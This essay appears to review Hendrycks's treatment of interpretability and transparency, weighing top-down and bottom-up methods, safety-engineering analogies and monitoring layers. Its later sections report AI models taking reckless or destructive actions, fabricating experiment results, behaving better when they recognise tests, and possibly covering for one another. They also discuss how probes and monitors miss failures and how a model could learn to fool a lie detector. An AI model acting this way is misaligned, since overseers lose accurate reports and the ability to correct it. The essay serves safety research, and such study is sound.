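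Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field has produced almost nothing of lasting value. Some of their examples, including feature visualization and saliency maps, aren't relevant here because Hendrycks's textbook treats them separately from mechanistic interpretability. A more relevant example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. By contrast, Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive whose optimism Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize, cites work in which interpretability helped researchers understand patterns that models had found in DNA and protein sequences.

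Some defenders of the field accept much of the complexity argument but dispute how much understanding safety requires. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that understanding a model completely, down to its neurons, is neither likely nor desirable. On this view, researchers need to develop affordable ways to screen models for deception in time, which doesn't require a complete explanation.

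### Both methods against simpler ones

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. One task was to detect a concept in a passage. The detection score is roughly the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The other task, scored from 0 to 2, was to steer a model into including the concept while still writing fluently and following its instructions.

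| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |

The last row shows Zou and colleagues' method, which did worse at steering than the sparse autoencoders that Hendrycks and Hiscott dismiss. But the difference in means is also a top-down method. It subtracts the average activations for passages without the concept from those for passages with it, and it was the best detector in the table. Zou and colleagues had also found that it performed best in their own experiments on how models represent well-being.

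The comparison was also somewhat unfair to their method. Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, although Zou and colleagues had found that pairs work better when they match in everything but the concept. Many of the concepts also concern particular words, and a program that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, so these results may not apply to a concept like honesty.

Poor labels explain part of the autoencoders' failure. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, although steering got slightly worse. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Autoencoders then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, but still less well than prompting. The researchers first filtered for features likely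 to affect the output and then kept only the best matches, so their result shows that some features steer well, but not that every concept has such a feature.

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. But it helps little when the concern is that a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

### Google DeepMind changes course

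That worry led to one of the best results so far for the top-down approach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

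DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used this case to explain its change of plan. The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. It now prefers problems on which it can measure progress, and it starts with the simplest method that might work. Nanda presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

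This supports Hendrycks's doubts about complete explanations, but not his judgment of what the field has achieved. DeepMind's researchers made autoencoder research a lower priority, but they still find autoencoders useful for discovering things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal or signs that it plans ahead. In the newsletter version of their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability as a whole. In the version on the AI Frontiers website, they more accurately mention only sparse autoencoders.

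Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, extend the bottom-up approach from features to something like circuits. For a single prompt, a graph traces which features strengthened or weakened later ones on the way to the output. Google DeepMind says this work by Anthropic has given insight into what drives particular behaviors. But learned features never reproduce the activations exactly, so a graph can't explain whatever its features miss, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that this error will disappear. It also reports that experiments on single components are hard to interpret because models often compensate when researchers disable a part, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small.

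### Does a direction keep its meaning?

The top-down approach can pick out a direction that represents something other than the intended concept. In the two-neuron example, v captured whatever differed between the two prompts, which might be honesty, playing a villain, or just the word "dishonest". A model that lies because someone told it to is following instructions, and its activations may be quite different from those of a model that lies to get its way. Accuracy on further prompts of the same kind can't rule out these other explanations.

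Zou and colleagues looked beyond such prompts, with mixed results. Their lie detector responded when a model had an incentive to lie about an exam grade, but also when it was only considering what a lie would achieve. A similar indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they acknowledge that it may not reliably track intent. Changing the activations provides a further check, since a direction can track a concept without affecting behavior. In their experiments on well-being, the direction that best classified the examples had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Even when changing a direction does alter behavior, the concept may not be the cause. DeepMind's researchers regard this as a central difficulty in work like the Sonnet experiment, where subtracting a direction might have side effects unrelated to awareness of tests.

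Features from sparse autoencoders don't solve the problem. Google DeepMind expected detectors built from them to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. Other tools are much easier to use because they translate activations into ordinary language. But *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool may report that a model was reasoning about being tested when the activations contain no such reasoning, which would be confabulation by the very tool meant to detect it.

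## How the book connects interpretability to safety engineering

In chapter 4, Hendrycks connects transparency to safety engineering by treating it as one of eight principles of safe design. He defines transparency as knowing enough about a system to interact with it safely. His example is an airplane's autopilot. A pilot should know how it works, how to switch it on and how to override it. Otherwise the pilot might fail to take over when necessary, or might switch it on or override it by accident.

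Hendrycks then moves to AI in two sentences. He writes that transparency research aims to give operators a better understanding of a deep network's internal decision-making, so that they can stay in control, anticipate poor or deceptive decisions and steer the system away from hazards. The step looks smaller than it is because he uses the word "transparency" both for what a pilot has to know about the controls and what they do, and for the study of activations described in chapter 3.

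A review question on the book's website, under *Safe Design Principles*, has even less to do with internal workings. It describes cabin crew who know a code that lets them into the cockpit if the pilot doesn't reply within a set time. The correct answer is "Transparency", though the crew needn't know how the lock works. The previous question uses the same door, which stays locked by default, as an example of giving each person only the access they need. Presumably the airline wants the crew to know the code and the passengers not to. Transparency in this sense therefore depends on the person and the task, and doesn't require openness to everyone.

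### An older, broader definition

Hendrycks takes the principle from his earlier paper with Mazeika, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which says that transparency "improves our ability to understand and reason about systems." The paper doesn't mention an operator or a point at which people know enough. Elsewhere, it describes transparency as a field of AI research in almost the same words. Under that definition, interpretability research contributes to transparency whenever it succeeds, but under the book's definition it contributes only if the understanding helps someone deal with the system safely. The book would need to argue that the understanding does help, and its two sentences about AI don't include such an argument.

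The newer definition is closer to safety engineering, though. Both works draw on Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Hendrycks and Mazeika adopt her view that safety is a property of a whole system of people and machines, and Hendrycks lists her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) among the chapter's sources. The book's principle is very close to Leveson's account, in which anyone who controls a process works from a mental model of it, and accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the process.

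Pilots of highly automated planes sometimes lose track of which mode the autopilot is in, so the plane does something they didn't expect, a problem researchers call mode confusion. Before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in 2018, Boeing had not even told pilots about MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The pilots didn't need the source code, but they needed to know that MCAS existed and how to stop it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) classify MCAS as a system failure, a type that often arises from unforeseen interactions between parts that each work as specified.

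Engineers have also wanted transparency for their own use. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published Luke Muehlhauser's survey *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. It describes a common view that inspecting a system allows kinds of verification that black-box testing does not. Here the people who need to understand the system are the experts who validate it, ideally before anyone relies on it. Muehlhauser also asks how much of a system's transparency depends on its interface. He mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which the crew of the US warship USS Vincennes shot down partly because of an unclear display. A better display would probably have helped them more than a proof that the software was correct.

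### Who needs to know what

Chapter 3 gives several further reasons for transparency, which concern different groups of people. Developers and operators want to foresee failures and notice new capabilities. People affected by an AI's decisions may have a right to an explanation. Courts have to assign blame, regulators could set minimum standards for how understandable AI systems must be, and auditors want to catch deception.

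One kind of knowledge probably wouldn't serve them all. Hendrycks's example of an affected person is someone facing a sentencing or probation decision. That person needs an explanation that accurately reflects how the system reached its decision and is simple enough to contest. A map of the network's circuits would be useless to them, and a plausible but false explanation could lead them to appeal on the wrong grounds. If they suspect that the system treats one group more harshly than another, the best evidence may come from comparing its decisions across groups, which doesn't require access to the network.

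Hendrycks's argument about legal liability is less convincing. He thinks we would be more justified in holding developers liable for a failure if they could have found and prevented its cause with transparency tools, since it may be unfair to blame people for systems they can't predict or understand. But by this standard, developers would be less accountable if their tools were worse. Courts can also hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product whether or not it understood the defect, so developers could be held accountable before interpretability improves. Transparency would be more useful for dividing the blame between people. Hendrycks points out that when humans and AIs make decisions together, the human operator may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Evidence about where the error arose could protect them.

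### What the pilot leaves to the engineers

If the principle is about what operators need, its link to the research is weak. A pilot can fly safely without reading the autopilot's code. Researchers can also understand a circuit without giving operators anything usable. For example, knowing which 26 attention heads help GPT-2 small choose between two names doesn't much help someone decide whether to trust its next paragraph. Operators mostly need to know what a system can access, where it tends to fail and how to stop it, and they can learn much of this from tests, documentation and a good interface.

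However, the pilot can safely ignore the code only because engineers have examined it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why testing could not replace that examination. A commercial airplane's critical systems should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Engineers can test for less time because they also examine the design. If the examination leaves them 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, then after n hours without failure, another 10n are likely.

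This suggests a better argument than the book's. An autopilot's safety depends on what its engineers know as well as on what the pilot knows. The operator of a deep network can learn its controls, but nobody understands its inner workings as engineers understand an autopilot's, because nobody designed them. Interpretability research might one day provide that understanding, but Bloomfield and Rushby think it is still some way from doing so, despite progress in linking concepts to clusters of neurons.

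The best reply on behalf of operators concerns deception. In chapter 3, Hendrycks observes that competent deception is inherently hard to distinguish from real helpfulness, and he hopes transparency tools could detect internal signs of it. Pilots can learn what to expect from an autopilot by watching it, because it doesn't recognize test flights and behave better during them. People can't learn what to expect from a deceptive model this way, because the behavior they watch is what misleads them. Similarly, the cockpit code is useful if the pilot has fainted, but it won't help the crew judge the intentions of a pilot who answers every call.

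This does give operators a reason to care about a model's internals, but they would need a reliable alarm rather than an understanding of the network. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the honest ones. In a million conversations, it would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and operators might soon start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

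Hendrycks warns at the start of chapter 4 that copying safety measures from one technology to another can mislead us or leave gaps. His autopilot example works partly because engineers built the autopilot to a specification and it has no tendency to deceive the pilot. He doesn't mention either fact, and neither is safe to assume about a deep network. He could fairly answer that the autopilot only illustrates a general principle, and that the principle does apply to AI.

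### Interpretability as one layer of defense

Interpretability could be useful without providing anything like an engineer's understanding. Another of the eight principles is defense in depth, the use of several layers of protection. Hendrycks explains it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each defense is a slice with holes and an accident can happen wherever the holes line up. As a rule of thumb, he assumes that each new layer removes about 90 percent of the remaining risk. Three such layers let through

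0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one failure in a thousand.

Hendrycks's plan for dealing with unexpected capabilities has several layers, and representation reading is only part of one. Developers would scale models up gradually, screen them with both behavioral tests and representation reading, release them in stages, and then monitor them for anomalies. This modest role suits the current state of the research much better than the hope of understanding a whole model.

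The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that each of the three still misses 10 percent of failures, but that half of these are the same ones, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it detects scrutiny. All three layers then miss 5 percent of failures together. Each also misses 5 of the remaining 95 percent, or about 5.3 percent of them. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets through is

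0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

This is one in 20, about fifty times as many as before. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would make almost no difference, but a much weaker layer that caught half of the shared failures, and nothing else, would cut the total to about one in 40.

Even a mediocre interpretability tool might be valuable if it misses different things from the behavioral tests, but this is hard to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, though modest confidence is possible. They also see no strong reason to expect independence, since some situations are hard for every system. Hendrycks warns of a related problem, that layers of defense can interfere with each other. For example, people who avoid all social contact to escape infection may end up with weaker immune systems. Similarly, if developers used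 a lie detector that reads a model's activations and trained the model to keep the reading low, the model might learn to lie without affecting the reading.

How the layers connect also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a filter against cyberattacks. A probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model. The two judgments together determine whether to block the conversation. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but the language model never receives the attacks that the probe misses. If each independently caught 90 percent of attacks, the pair would catch only 81 percent, whereas they would catch 99 percent if either could block a conversation alone. Developers can compensate by lowering the probe's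 threshold for flagging conversations.

### Guarding what nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to opacity with a different approach, which they call the dependability perspective. Engineers trust the AI components as little as possible and surround them with simpler components that they can check thoroughly. For example, a neural network might fly a drone within a fixed area while a conventional navigation system checks the drone's position. If the drone leaves that area, a conventional guidance system takes over, so nobody has to understand how the network steers.

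They also describe the layers of protection at nuclear power plants. One system runs the plant efficiently, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the second fails. Only the shutdown system guarantees safety, and engineers have verified it to a very high standard. The other layers mainly make shutdowns rarer. Relying on one system for the guarantee avoids the problem with multiplying failure rates, which requires assuming that the layers fail independently.

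This approach also fits Hendrycks's list, since fail-safes and strict limits on access can protect people from a system they don't understand. It works best when an ordinary program can check whether the system is behaving safely. A rule like "stay inside this area" is easy to check, but "don't hit pedestrians" is much harder because the checking program has to recognize pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her. The car's software kept switching her classification between categories such as vehicle and bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path.

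It is hard to imagine what a simple guard would measure to enforce a rule like "don't deceive the user". Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will have to rely to some extent on their AI components. Interpretability seems most worthwhile in these cases, because weak evidence about a model's internals is more valuable when no strong guard is available.

### Internal evidence before a release

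Anthropic already includes such evidence in its safety assessments. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on it, including the experiments that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Later assessments show more clearly how much the evidence counts.

In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it ran most of its key evaluations both with and without suppressing this awareness. Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on an open-ended search for problems. Anthropic thought this search would probably have found misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but probably not those that appear only in contexts it hadn't studied. It acknowledged that it didn't understand the model's internal states well enough to judge definitively from them alone, so it also relied on the model's limited capabilities, its training and its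 similarity to earlier models. METR's outside review, *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), lists interpretability alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing as evidence for one of Anthropic's four main claims.

Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported signs in its activations that it was aware of transgressing. The model's behavior hadn't shown whether it was aware. This evidence is useful because a model that doesn't recognize a rule and one that ignores it can behave identically but may need different corrections.

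In September, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a tool that translates Mythos 5.1's activations into ordinary language. In one coding session, the model could not run code but reported that one of its strategies had won "in my runs". According to the tool, the model was inventing the experiment. Anyone who knew the setup could tell that the report was false, but the tool's output suggests that it was not an innocent mistake, provided the translation wasn't itself made up. In another case, the model responded well to a simulated user who had become heavily dependent on it, but the tool indicated that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. That makes its good conduct weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user.

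Anthropic did not consider any of these findings from inside Mythos 5.1 a sign of significant misalignment, and it kept its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment at "low". It had raised the rating from "very low" in August because of the models' behavior in incidents during cybersecurity tests.

The internal check was also far from independent. The investigator read transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged, so it was unlikely to find problems that didn't show in behavior. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. And one Claude model was interpreting another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues of an earlier assessment that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic considered whether its models might cover for one another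 and judged it unlikely, partly because staff had spent tens of hours reading transcripts. But models with similar training could overlook the same problem without colluding, so an evaluator from a different family would be a better safeguard.
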